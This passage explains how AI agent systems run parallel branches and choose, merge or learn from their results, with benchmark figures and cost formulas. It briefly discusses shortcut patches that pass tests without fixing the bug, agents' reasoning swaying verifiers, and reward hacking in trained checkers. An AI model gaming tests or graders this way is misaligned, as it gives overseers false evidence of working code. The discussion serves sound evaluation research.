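### A model that checks its own parallel runs

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) applies pairwise checking without a separate verifier. Several copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model, attempt a task in parallel, and the same model then chooses among the attempts using the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* method. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, it compares five attempts, two at a time. For each pair, it checks whether the agent met the requirements, whether the terminal output supports this, and whether any errors remain unresolved.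 It makes each check twice, swapping the order of the two attempts.

The model answers with a letter from A to T, but the system doesn't simply take the most likely letter. It averages all twenty grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each, which separates trajectories that would otherwise tie. It then converts the average scores R of the two trajectories into a probability that i is better than j:

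p = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

The trajectory with the highest average across its comparisons wins. With K = 5, success rose from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a harder software benchmark. With K = 3, it rose from 71.5% to 79.8% on BrowseComp, which poses difficult web research questions, closing about 70% of the gap. On three versions of SWE-bench, also with K = 3, the gains were only 1.1 to 2.4 points. Either the model missed correct patches there, or the three attempts at each bug mostly succeeded or failed together.

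NVIDIA also plots accuracy against GPU time on SWE-bench Pro, but only for single runs of different models, so the plot doesn't show whether the parallel runs were worth the extra computing. On that benchmark, three attempts gained 2.4 points and used about three times the computing of one, not counting any judging.

A judge can also look beyond the transcript. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) runs the judge as an agent and asks it for evidence instead of a score. Given five attempts at each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, the judge picked a successful one for 80 tasks. The same model picked a successful one for 74 when it read only transcripts, using the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* method. That method's developers report a result equivalent to about 78 tasks with a different model. An advantage of two to six tasks is promising but small.

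### When ten runs are no better than one

The most discouraging results come from *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which collected real agent trajectories from tasks in areas such as finance, robotics and office work, and asked judges to decide whether each had succeeded. The judges saw the task, the trajectory, the files it produced and the written instructions, or "skills", the agent had received.

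The researchers then simulated best-of-K with the stored trajectories. For each task, they drew K trajectories at random, had the judge accept or reject each one, and picked at random among those it accepted. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time. With GPT-5.2 as the judge and K = 10, the selected runs succeeded 22.3% of the time, so the nine extra runs did not improve the success rate. The drop is too small to mean much, since 22.3% is 25 successes in 112 trials and one more would have closed the gap.

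GPT-5.2's verdicts on the 203 test trajectories show why. It accepted about 102 of them, but only 22 of those (21.6%) had succeeded. That is slightly below the 23% success rate of the whole set, so its approval did not help identify successful trajectories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized 43 of the 47 successful trajectories, but it accepted about 167 in total. Its picks at K = 10 succeeded 29.5% of the time.

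Giving the judge tools to open the files helped only a little, raising Sonnet's figure to 33.9%. Better instructions helped more. Han and colleagues wrote a guide that has the judge plan its checks and record its findings before deciding, and they revised it repeatedly using the judge's mistakes on other tasks. The first version made results worse (30.4%), but the fourth cut wrong acceptances from 105 to 71 and raised success at K = 10 to 45.5%. A team that relies on a judge should therefore test it on some of the team's own finished tasks, where the right verdict is known, before running extra branches.

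### Why wrong branches win more often than they should

Choosing the highest score favors branches that the selector overrates. A branch's score reflects its quality plus the selector's error, so the top score in a large group often belongs to a branch with an unusually large error in its favor. Singh and colleagues give an example with 16 solutions, only one of them correct. When the solutions were scored individually, the correct one got 8 out of 10 and a wrong one got 10. Each additional wrong solution gives the selector another chance to make this kind of mistake.

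With pass/fail tests, shortcuts are the bigger worry. Suppose 5% of the shop's branches would find the real repair, while 15% would write an easier shortcut like Branch B's patch. Three-quarters of the patches that pass would then be wrong, and running more branches wouldn't change that proportion. This can happen even if no agent intends to cheat, because the tests remove only the patches that fail.

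Raghavendra and colleagues provide some evidence of how often tests miss such problems. They looked at patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's official tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed requirements as meaningful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or ignored an unusual case. It attributed the other 46% to faults in the rubric, such as demanding one particular solution. The 54% is not an error rate for the tests, because the sample included only patches the rubric had already marked down, and GPT-5 was checking its own grades. But the result suggests that patches like Branch B occur even in a benchmark that people selected by hand for quality.

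The problem gets worse if a team also trains its agent on the selector's scores, because training then rewards whatever the selector overrates. Singh and colleagues had to guard against two such failures when they trained one model to both write and check solutions. The checker could earn a safe reward by giving everything a middling score, so they rewarded only confident, correct scores. The writer could drift towards empty solutions, which are easy for the checker to mark as wrong, so they never trained the checker on a pair of wrong solutions.

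### Defenses and their limits

Held-out tests are the most direct protection. The team keeps some tests where no branch can read or run them, and runs them only on the finished patches. A hidden test with five discounted items would have caught Branch B. However, hiding tests leaves the agents with fewer to work with, and a hidden test still covers only the cases its author thought of. It also gradually loses its value if the team keeps sending agents back after failures, because the agents learn something about the test from each result.

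The grader should see what a branch did rather than what the agent says about it. Raghavendra and colleagues gave their graders only the final patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can sway a verifier. However, this also withholds useful evidence, such as the terminal output that NVIDIA's method relies on. A reasonable compromise is to keep command output and remove the agent's commentary.

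Using several judges helps only a little. Han and colleagues took a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At K = 10, the candidates chosen this way succeeded 31.3% of the time, which was only about two points better than the best single model and worse than the vote's result at K = 5. Voting removes mistakes that one judge makes and the others don't, but all three models accepted too many plausible failures. For the same reason, asking one judge repeatedly reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias. Combining selectors that use different evidence, such as a test suite and a rubric, is probably better than adding another model that reads the same transcript.

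The system can also abstain, committing nothing when no branch is good enough. Comparison alone can't do this, because one of two bad patches always wins. The winner must also meet a minimum standard, such as a rubric score of 0.7. Behavior Judge has a limited version of this. It is instructed to prefer a run that reports the task as impossible over one that doesn't do what the user asked. How well abstaining works depends on how accurately the selector recognizes acceptable work. GPT-5.2 rejected 25 of the 47 successful trajectories in SkillTV-Bench, so a system that relied on its rejections would have discarded more than half of the successful work.

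When the system abstains or two selectors disagree, a person should decide. A person can, for example, ask a colleague how the discount rule is supposed to work, which most automatic selectors can't do. But people can't read sixteen patches carefully, and they may approve whatever comes with a confident summary, so it makes sense to show them two candidates and how they differ. For the invoicing bug, one candidate would fix the rounding and the other would subtract a cent.

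## What to keep from the branches that lose

When the shop commits Branch A, the system deletes Branches B and C, which together took eleven minutes of work. Branch C's changes should be deleted, because the newer library and the rewritten price column didn't help fix the bug. But the work on Branch C also revealed that the library isn't the cause and that the checkout script sends email to real customers. Deleting those findings would be wasteful, because they would help the next person or agent who works on this code.

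A losing branch's changes are out of date once the winner commits, but most of what the branch found stays true. A system can try to merge the changes anyway, have another agent write a new answer from all the attempts, or pass what the branch learned to a fresh attempt.

### Why two passing patches can fail together

Suppose the shop merges Branches A and B instead of choosing between them. The patches edit different lines, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict. Each patch passes the test on its own, but the merged program fails it because it rounds the total to $26.87, then subtracts a cent as Branch B's patch instructs, and returns $26.86.

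*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. In a textual conflict, the merge tool can't reconcile the edits and stops. In a build conflict, the text merges but the combined program doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles, but the patches rest on contradictory assumptions, as in the shop. BranchFS avoids all three because it never merges branches. Wang and Zheng leave merging to future work, starting with changes to different files, a restriction that would prevent only textual conflicts.

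Branches A and B clash, as rival repairs might, but good patches for separate tasks can clash too. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example. One agent adds a cache that stores each price after the program looks it up, and makes the existing update function clear the stored price. Another agent, starting from the same original code, adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database. With both patches in place, the program looks up a price of 100, the new function lowers it to 80, and the next lookup still returns 100 because the new function doesn't clear the cache.

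It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In 108 constructed runs, a script changed a function's name, arguments or return type while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version. Merging caused new test failures in 105 of them. In 834 runs on pairs of real tasks from Django, a web framework, merging caused one new test failure. Neither figure describes unreviewed branches, because the conflicts in the first set were deliberate and the Django tasks came from changes that people had already reviewed and perhaps made compatible.

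An accurate message about the other agent's finished change prevented failure in 89 of the 108 constructed runs, but isolated branches don't receive such messages. A builder who merges anyway should run the same full set of tests on each patch alone and on the merged code. Xia and colleagues at first ran more tests on the merged code than on the individual patches, so they blamed merging for failures that one patch had caused by itself.

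An agent that merges branches also needs the original task description. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), one agent stored a program's student records as a list and another stored them as a dictionary. When the merging agent had the full specification, its code passed 30 of 31 tests. When it had only an accurate report of the conflicts, its code passed two.

### Building a patch from pieces

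*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchFusion, a program that first picks the candidate patch that agrees best with the others. It then looks for individual edits that several candidates share and, under strict conditions, rebuilds the patch from those edits. It runs no tests and calls no language model.

One Django bug needed changes in two places. Each change appeared in three of the six candidate patches, but none of the six was a complete repair. PatchFusion fixed the bug by combining the two changes, which no selector could have done.

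Such cases are rare. On the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, with candidates from six coding systems, PatchFusion fixed 426. The best single system fixed 396, and at least one candidate was correct for 443. Without its combining step, PatchFusion fixed 421, so most of its gain over the best single system came from choosing among the candidates. It also relies on agreement among candidates, which is less useful when the branches share a mistake.

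DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed 396 bugs when it picked one of the candidate patches, but only 317 when it combined them into a new one. In 96 cases the new patch couldn't be applied to the code. For 92 bugs, the model was given a correct candidate but wrote a different patch that failed. An agent that could test its patch would probably avoid some of these errors, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that its coding model benefited from comparing its candidates and composing a new one.

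### Writing one answer from several attempts

Research answers are easier to combine than code because many of their facts stand on their own. *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes an agent, also called KARL, that answers questions by searching large document collections. Databricks tested it on six kinds of task:

- finding the one person or thing that fits several clues
- writing biomedical reports
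- calculating figures from financial filings
- listing everything that meets a condition
- solving programming problems from documentation
- gathering facts from a company's internal notes

K copies of the agent answer the question independently. The system then gives their final answers, without the search histories, to one more run of the same model, which can search again before it writes its own answer.

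On the internal notes, with K = 5, the aggregated answer was better than all five attempts in 23.7% of cases. For a question about which companies cared about a certain topic and why, the aggregating run joined different parts of the same point from two attempts. It also kept a point that only two of the five attempts had found. A selector can never beat the best attempt, so this is an advantage of aggregation, although the test has only 57 questions. In the other 76.3% of cases, the aggregated answer was no better than the best attempt and may sometimes have been worse.

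Aggregation added little work. With ten attempts, the extra run needed an average of 1.3 to 3.7 model calls, depending on the task. The benefit of adding more attempts shrank beyond 15. Databricks thinks this is because further attempts found little new and made the prompt longer.

KARL's aggregating run can't check how an attempt reached its answer. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AggAgent, which can do this by searching the full trajectories by keyword and reading the steps that look relevant. The table gives AggAgent's scores when it combines eight attempts by the model MiniMax-M2.5. The last two rows are for tasks with long written answers, which a language model graded against lists of criteria.

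| Task | Single attempt | Attempt with the highest stated confidence | New answer from final answers only | New answer by AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 50.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | 40.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| HealthBench-Hard (medical questions) | 9.7 | 8.8 | 21.8 | 24.5 |

On search questions about hard-to-find facts, picking one attempt did almost as well as writing a new answer, but it didn't help on questions that needed long answers. Because an agent's own confidence is a weak basis for picking, Lee, Yen and colleagues also tested a version of AggAgent that had to adopt one attempt's answer unchanged. This version also did much worse than writing a new answer on the long-answer questions, and the gap was smaller on the search questions. They explain that a search answer tends to be clearly right or wrong,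 while the good parts of a long answer are spread over several attempts. Grading by criteria may exaggerate the difference, since it rewards answers that cover more points. AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts.

### Giving the lessons to a fresh attempt

Unlike a report, a repair has to run, so *ReGE* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discards every change and keeps only the lessons from the attempts. A model first makes four attempts at a task. The same model then acts as a coach. In one call, it reads shortened records of all four attempts and writes a step-by-step plan with exact commands, useful facts and mistakes to avoid. A fifth run starts from the original state with this plan. Neither the coach nor the fifth run gets information on which attempts succeeded.

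An example from AndroidWorld, a set of phone-app tasks, shows how failed attempts can help. The agent had to open a web page stored on the phone, read five numbers and multiply them. The first four attempts used up their 22 steps without finishing. But two of them had discovered that tapping the file did nothing and that a long press led to a menu for opening it in the browser. The fifth run used that route immediately and finished in 19 steps.

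The next table compares ReGE with a single run and with having a judge pick one of the four attempts. It gives the percentage of tasks solved, first for GPT-5.6 Luna and then for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Benchmark | Single run | Picked from four | Fifth run with ReGE's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 41.6 / 40.4 | 54.0 / 38.2 | 56.2 / 50.6 |
| Spider2-Lite (database questions) | 59.3 / 57.8 | 63.7 / 61.5 | 66.7 / 63.7 |
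| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 53.8 / 61.4 | 57.9 / 64.9 | 58.8 / 67.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 64.1 / 74.3 | 74.0 / 84.7 | 76.6 / 87.5 |
| Average | 54.7 / 58.5 | 62.4 / 62.3 | 64.6 / 67.3 |

ReGE scored nine to ten points higher than a single run, but only 2.2 and 5.0 points higher than having a judge pick one of the four attempts. Much of the 5.0-point gain comes from Terminal-Bench, where the judge's picks for Claude did worse than a single run. Once the four attempts exist, the plan and the fifth run together cost $0.034 per task in a comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna, slightly less than one ordinary run.

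The coach may not be necessary. On 290 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Liang and colleagues had Claude's fifth run follow one complete trajectory that a judge had selected. This run solved 89.3% of the questions, compared with 88.3% when it followed the coach's plan, which drew on all four earlier attempts, and it used about 20% fewer tokens. In a third version, the coach wrote an explanation and a proposed answer instead of a plan, and the run solved 90.7%. One percentage point is about three questions, so the three versions performed about equally well.

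Giving the new run a single trajectory can lower its success rate. On AndroidWorld tasks where the judge had picked a successful attempt, GPT's fifth run solved 72.6% with the trajectory, 87.6% with the combined plan and 82.1% with no help. The new run may treat the task as already done because the trajectory ends in success. On Terminal-Bench, the trajectory did better than the plan, at 97.9% compared with 89.4%.

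Records of each attempt's steps helped most when few attempts produced an answer. On 300 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the success rate was 85.0% with a coach that saw only final answers and 88.3% with one that also saw the steps. Where only one of the four attempts had submitted an answer, the rates were 47.4% and 94.7%, though there were only 19 such questions. When all four attempts failed, ReGE seldom solved the task, and on Spider2-Lite it never did with either model.

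Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, use the same idea on a larger scale. They summarize sixteen attempts, select four of the summaries, start sixteen fresh runs with them, and pick one result. With Claude Opus 4.5, success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.9% to 77.6%. The method also solved a few command-line tasks that all sixteen first attempts had failed. It needs 32 runs in two rounds, so it costs more and takes longer. If the first round can affect the outside world, the system must hold back or offset those effects before the second round repeats them.

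### When to combine and when to pick

Combining branches makes sense when someone can check or remove one part without affecting the rest. If three branches research a rental market, a price that only one of them found can go into the final report with its source. If the price is wrong, the reader can delete that line.

Plans and code usually lack this property. In the Lisbon example, combining Branch 1's cheap flight with Branch 3's hotel would land the traveler nine hours before check-in. For changes to a shared system, such as a codebase or a set of bookings, it is safer to commit one branch that passed its checks as a whole. A fresh run with lessons also fits this rule, because it produces one agent's complete work.

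A builder who wants to combine branches can treat the combined version as one more branch, with the same tests and selector as the others. If it fails, the best original is still available, a fallback that DeepSeek's rewritten patches didn't have.

### What records of discarded branches are good for

A log of the losing branches helps explain the choice. Branch B finished first and passed every test, so someone who sees only the final code may wonder why the shop waited five more minutes for Branch A. Branch B's patch, if kept, makes the reason obvious. Xia and colleagues suggest recording the shared starting version, each branch's patch and the intermediate states to measure how often parallel patches clash. A team could also use these records to rerun a selection with better tests.

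Winners' logs alone also give a misleading picture of how an agent behaves. With ten branches per task, they cover a tenth of the runs, and the best-behaved tenth if the selector prefers clean runs. If a losing branch emailed a customer, a team that deletes its log along with its files may never learn where the email came from. The team also needs a losing branch's booking numbers to cancel what it booked.

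Failed attempts are useful as training data because a model can learn from the difference between better and worse attempts at the same task. *KARL* trains on groups of attempts at one question. If G is the number of attempts and rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, the group's baseline is

V = β ln((1/G) Σ exp(rᵢ/β))

where β is a constant that controls how much the best attempts count. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above V and less likely if it is below. With β = 1 and two correct attempts out of eight, V is 0.36, so a correct attempt scores +0.64 and a wrong one −0.36. If all eight are correct, V is 1 and every difference is zero. Databricks therefore drops questions that the agent always or never gets right. A log that contained only winners would be equally useless for this method.

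Losing attempts can also reveal a faulty test, so when most branches lose in the same way, the test is worth reviewing along with the branches. One of KARL's generated training questions asked which company's first chief executive was not a founder, and the reference answer was Tesla. Seven of eight attempts correctly answered Apple, but the grader marked them wrong. A second model reviewed the disagreement and removed the question.

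Keeping these logs also multiplies copies of sensitive data. If each branch reads customer records or prints a password, K logs may contain it, and most of them belong to branches that nobody reviewed. Storing less helps, and the systems above can work with partial records. AggAgent lost at most 2.8 points on average without the agents' reasoning text. ReGE leaves out the raw results of tool calls and keeps at most 200 characters of reasoning and 160 characters of each command per step. Shortening a log doesn't make it safe, since most passwords fit within 160 characters.

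## How many branches to run

A losing branch usually costs about as much to run as the winner, so ten branches cost roughly ten times as much as a single run. How much they improve the result depends on how often a single run is right and how well the selector tells right results from wrong ones. A team can measure both, then use a short formula to calculate the success rate for any number of branches, K.

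### From coverage to success

Suppose each run has probability p of being correct, independently of the others. All K runs fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one is correct is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^K

At p = 0.4, coverage is 40% with one branch, 64% with two, 87% with four and 98% with eight.

Coverage is the success rate of a perfect selector. A more realistic selector accepts or rejects each branch separately, then commits one of the accepted branches at random. If it accepts none, it commits nothing. Let t be the probability that it accepts a correct branch and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The probability that a branch is correct and the selector accepts it is

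a = tp

and the probability that the selector accepts a branch, right or wrong, is

s = a + f(1 − p)

The selector accepts at least one of K branches with probability 1 − (1 − s)^K. Any accepted branch is correct with probability a/s, however many others the selector accepted, so

success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^K)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula, along with a longer version for branches from several models.

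Suppose p = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Then a is 0.36 and s is 0.48. Success is 36% with one branch, 55% with two, 70% with four and 75% with eight. Although coverage with eight branches is 98%, adding more barely improves success. The selector nearly always accepts something by then, but a quarter of what it accepts is wrong, so success can't exceed a/s, or 75%.

Rejecting more of the wrong branches raises the ceiling most. If f falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the ceiling rises to 92%. If t rises from 0.9 to 1 instead, the ceiling is only 77%. With the stricter selector, running four branches succeeds 80% of the time, which the original selector can't match with any number of branches.

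With a single branch, this selector does worse than no selector (36% compared with 40%) because it rejects one correct branch in ten and has no other branch to choose. Iyengar found a larger loss on real bugs, where filtering the patches from an agent's single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. His planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

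Selectors that commit the highest-scoring branch have a different ceiling, the share of correct branches among those with the very highest scores. Choosing this way can be better or worse than picking at random among accepted branches. Taking the highest score was 5 to 12 points better than relying on judges' approval on one set of mathematics problems, but worse than asking a single judge once on a set of graduate science questions.

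### Hard tasks lower the curve

The formula applies to tasks that are all equally hard, but real tasks vary. Suppose p is 0.7 for half of the tasks and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.4, and the selector is the same as before:

| Branches (K) | Coverage, equal tasks | Success, equal tasks | Coverage, mixed tasks | Success, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 40% | 36% |
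| 2 | 64% | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| 4 | 87% | 70% | 67% | 57% |
| 8 | 98% | 75% | 78% | 61% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% | 100% | 62% |

On the mixed tasks, the success rate rises more slowly as branches are added and levels off at a lower value. In the hard half of these tasks, there are nine wrong branches for every correct one, so two-thirds of the branches the selector accepts are wrong.

Measured results look more like the mixed case. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of 128 mathematics problems on an average try. If the problems were all equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the model's measured success on each problem. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on the logic of video games, reports that Qwen-3.8-Max solves 45.4% of tasks on an average attempt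 and 62.5% in at least one of three attempts. Independent attempts at equally hard tasks would have given 84%.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 147,002 runs by coding agents in four combinations of model and software. The correlation between two attempts at the same bug ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. By the rough formula for the effective number of attempts, a correlation of 0.71 means that any number of branches is worth at most 1.4 independent ones. A team that chooses K using only the average success rate will therefore expect far too much from the later branches.

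### When another branch does harm

So far, a wrong commit has counted the same as no commit. In practice, it may be much worse, since a bad patch can overcharge customers for weeks before anyone notices.

Let a correct commit be worth 1 and a wrong one cost c. If all tasks are equally hard, committing is worthwhile only if

c < a/(s − a)

In the first example, the limit is 0.36/0.12, or 3. Below this limit, each extra branch adds some value, though perhaps not enough to justify running it. Above it, committing any plan loses value, and running more branches increases the loss.

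With mixed tasks, the net value can rise and then fall as branches are added. If a wrong commit loses as much value as a correct one adds (c = 1), a hundred tasks have a net value of 24 with one branch, 30 with two or three, 29 with four and 26 with eight. With c = 2, one branch is best, and the net values are 12, 10, 1 and −9 for one, two, four and eight branches. Extra branches mostly help on hard tasks, because earlier branches have usually solved the easy ones, but on hard tasks the selector accepts more wrong branches than correct ones.

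A late acceptance is therefore weaker evidence than an early one. In the mixed example, if the selector accepts the first branch it checks, that branch is correct 75% of the time. If it has already rejected three, the task is probably one of the hard ones, and if it accepts the fourth, that branch is correct only 43% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics. When people rechecked answers that had passed an automatic check, the answers that had taken a model more attempts were wrong more often.

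*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how many attempts were worth making on short programming problems. The researchers sampled 200 programs per problem, accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests, and checked them against a much larger set of tests. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the attempts were treated as free. When the harm was great enough, making no attempts was best. The models were from the now old Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

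Better models don't remove the problem, because their mistakes are harder for tests to catch. On the same benchmark, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A program that passed was still more likely to be right if it came from GPT-4o, because GPT-4o wrote far fewer wrong programs. But f depends on both the model and the selector, so a team has to measure it again when either changes.

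A faulty selector can cancel the benefit of extra attempts. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models 100 programming-contest problems each. With one attempt, the models solved 419 of the 500 model-problem pairs. When each model wrote three programs and then judged them itself, the total fell to 376, a loss of 8.6 percentage points. The judge often returned no usable choice, so the system submitted nothing. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437 at no extra cost.

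Choosing among the programs by running them on the examples printed with each problem worked better than relying on the model's own judgment. It reached 450 with two programs and 453 with three, so the third added almost nothing. A contest has no penalty for a wrong answer, so submitting something was always better than submitting nothing. A company that loses money on bad patches should usually let the selector choose none of them.

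### One at a time or all at once

If a reliable check exists, a system can run one branch, check it, and start another only after a failure. At p = 0.4 with a limit of four, it stops after one run 40% of the time. On average, it needs

(1 − (1 − p)^K) / p = 0.87 / 0.4 = 2.2 runs

Running all four at once takes four runs and has the same 87% chance of success. The extra 1.8 runs buy a shorter wait. A compromise is to start two and add two more only if both fail:

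| Schedule | Runs on average | Rounds of waiting on average | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Two, then two more if needed | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Four at once | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With the five-item test added to the shop's suite, running the three branches together takes nine minutes and uses 20 branch-minutes of computing. Running them one at a time in random order takes 14.5 minutes on average and uses 14.5 branch-minutes. Saving five and a half minutes is probably worth the extra computing if a developer is waiting for the repair, but it isn't for a job that runs overnight.

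Even with an imperfect check, running branches one at a time and committing the first accepted one gives the same success rate as running all K and picking an accepted one at random, provided that the selector judges each branch separately. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for repeated attempts at a single step, where the share of wrong acceptances stays the same as the number of attempts varies. With the selector from the first example and a limit of four branches, the system needs 1.9 runs on average. A selector that compares branches needs at least two of them to finish before it can choose, so running them one at a time saves fewer runs.

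Stopping early saves less when many tasks are too hard for the models. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted answer cost 5% to 25% less, with about the same success rate. The models never solved most of those problems, so many tasks used their whole budget. Spending the savings on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

The second attempt can also use more reasoning effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines a policy that runs a model at its lowest reasoning setting and retries once at the highest if the first attempt fails. Suppose a low-effort run costs $0.20 and solves half of the tasks, while a high-effort run costs $1. The policy costs $0.20 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.70 per task on average, and it also keeps any low-effort successes that a high-effort run would have missed. It costs less than always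 using high effort whenever the price of a low-effort run is less than its success rate times the price of a high-effort run. The analysis assumes a reliable outside check, so a team with a weak test suite should expect smaller benefits.

If branches are scored rather than passed or failed, the system can compare the best result so far with the likely gain from another try. Economists call this the Pandora's box problem. A player pays a fee to open each box, which contains an unknown prize, then decides when to stop and keeps the best prize found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies a version of this to chat answers and matches the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while generating 15% to 35% fewer. The scores came from a reward model, so the result doesn't measure how often an agent's work is correct.

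### Stopping weak branches early

A system could also start many branches and drop the unpromising ones before they finish. This works only if early progress predicts which branch will succeed, and for coding agents it mostly doesn't.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of each run from its first 20,000 tokens, by which point most agents in their main dataset had run tests. Their predictors included counts of the agent's actions and a small language model trained on the task. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same bug, the predictors did no better than chance at picking the successful one. They did slightly better at telling easy bugs from hard ones. The results of other attempts at a bug predicted a run's outcome far better than anything in its early steps. A system can therefore use finished attempts to decide which tasks to give more branches, but it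 has little basis for choosing among unfinished attempts.

They also simulated stopping the lowest-scoring half of the runs and starting again with the rest of a 75,000-token budget. Qwen3-Coder's success rate was 41.5% with restarts and 46.2% when every run continued. Across all settings, letting runs continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 comparisons. A restart discards everything the agent has learned about the code, and the new attempt may run out of tokens.

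Restarts help more when they keep the old work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) stops a run that seems likely to fail and gives the new run access to its edits. In its best result, this raised success by 5.2 points, to 71.8%, and used 43.8% more tokens. Restarting from scratch raised success by 0.2 points and used 18.2% more tokens. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) argues that a test of a failure predictor should therefore include what the system does after the alarm and how likely it is to succeed with the remaining budget.

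Early stopping works better on tasks that produce a meaningful score along the way. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) starts twelve runs with different agent software. It keeps the best five after a quarter of a full run, two after half and one after three-quarters. This costs as much as five complete runs:

12 × ¼ + 5 × ¼ + 2 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 5

The schedule beat both five full runs of one program and an unpruned mixture on the same budget. A bug that is either fixed or not gives no such intermediate score. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tries to provide one by grading unfinished coding runs against task-specific criteria. It matched the best competing method with 15.3% of the tokens on one model and 74.2% on another, so the savings on a third model are hard to predict. For training, the system wrote the criteria from past runs, which a team with a new bug won't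 have.

Successful branches also tend to run longer than they need to. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In their main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch. The medians for GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were also in this range, at 36% and 54%. Depending on the model and benchmark, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and failed.

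These figures are the most that a perfect stopping rule could save. The agents couldn't see the hidden tests, and they spent at least about half of the extra steps checking their work. If the shop's system stopped each branch as soon as the original tests passed, it would commit Branch B's one-cent patch even sooner.

### What an extra success costs

Each extra branch is worth less than the one before. In the formula with equally hard tasks, going from K branches to K + 1 raises success by

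a(1 − s)^K

With a = 0.36 and s = 0.48, the second branch adds 19 percentage points to the success rate, the third 10, the fourth 5 and the fifth 3. If a success is worth $20 and each branch costs $1, the fourth branch is worth $1.01 and the fifth only $0.53, so it is best to run four. If a wrong commit also costs $20, it is best to run three.

For a real example, take Behavior Judge, which raised success from 62.6% to 69.9% by choosing among ten GPT-5 runs at $0.72 each. The cost table from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues doesn't make clear whether the $0.11 for describing what an agent did covers one run or all ten:

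| | $0.11 per run | $0.11 for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs | $7.20 | $7.20 |
| Descriptions | $1.10 | $0.11 |
| Judging | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Total per task | $8.33 | $7.34 |
| Added cost over one run | $7.61 | $6.62 |
| Cost per extra task solved | $104 | $91 |

A single run costs $1.15 per task solved, so each extra success costs about 80 to 90 times as much. That may be reasonable if each failure takes an employee several hours to fix, but not if it takes ten minutes.

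Later runs cost more per additional task solved. If each description costs $0.11, the first three extra runs cost about $50 to $70 per additional task, and the next six cost about $150 to $260. With four runs, success was 66.5% in one of the paper's tests and 68.0% in another.

The ten runs were also no faster than one. A run took 15 minutes on average, writing the descriptions took another seven, and judging took almost four. The system could save some of this time by writing each description while its run was still in progress.

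Selection can use more tokens than the runs when the selector reads complete trajectories. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured a standard selection process for the coding agent DeepSWE-Preview. With 16 candidates per bug, generating them took about 850,000 tokens, and selecting one took about 1,050,000. They replaced the first reading of all 16 trajectories with a filter that uses the agent model's internal activations, and ran the token-intensive checks on only the best eight. This cut the selection tokens by 62% without lowering the success rate. The filter requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't provide.

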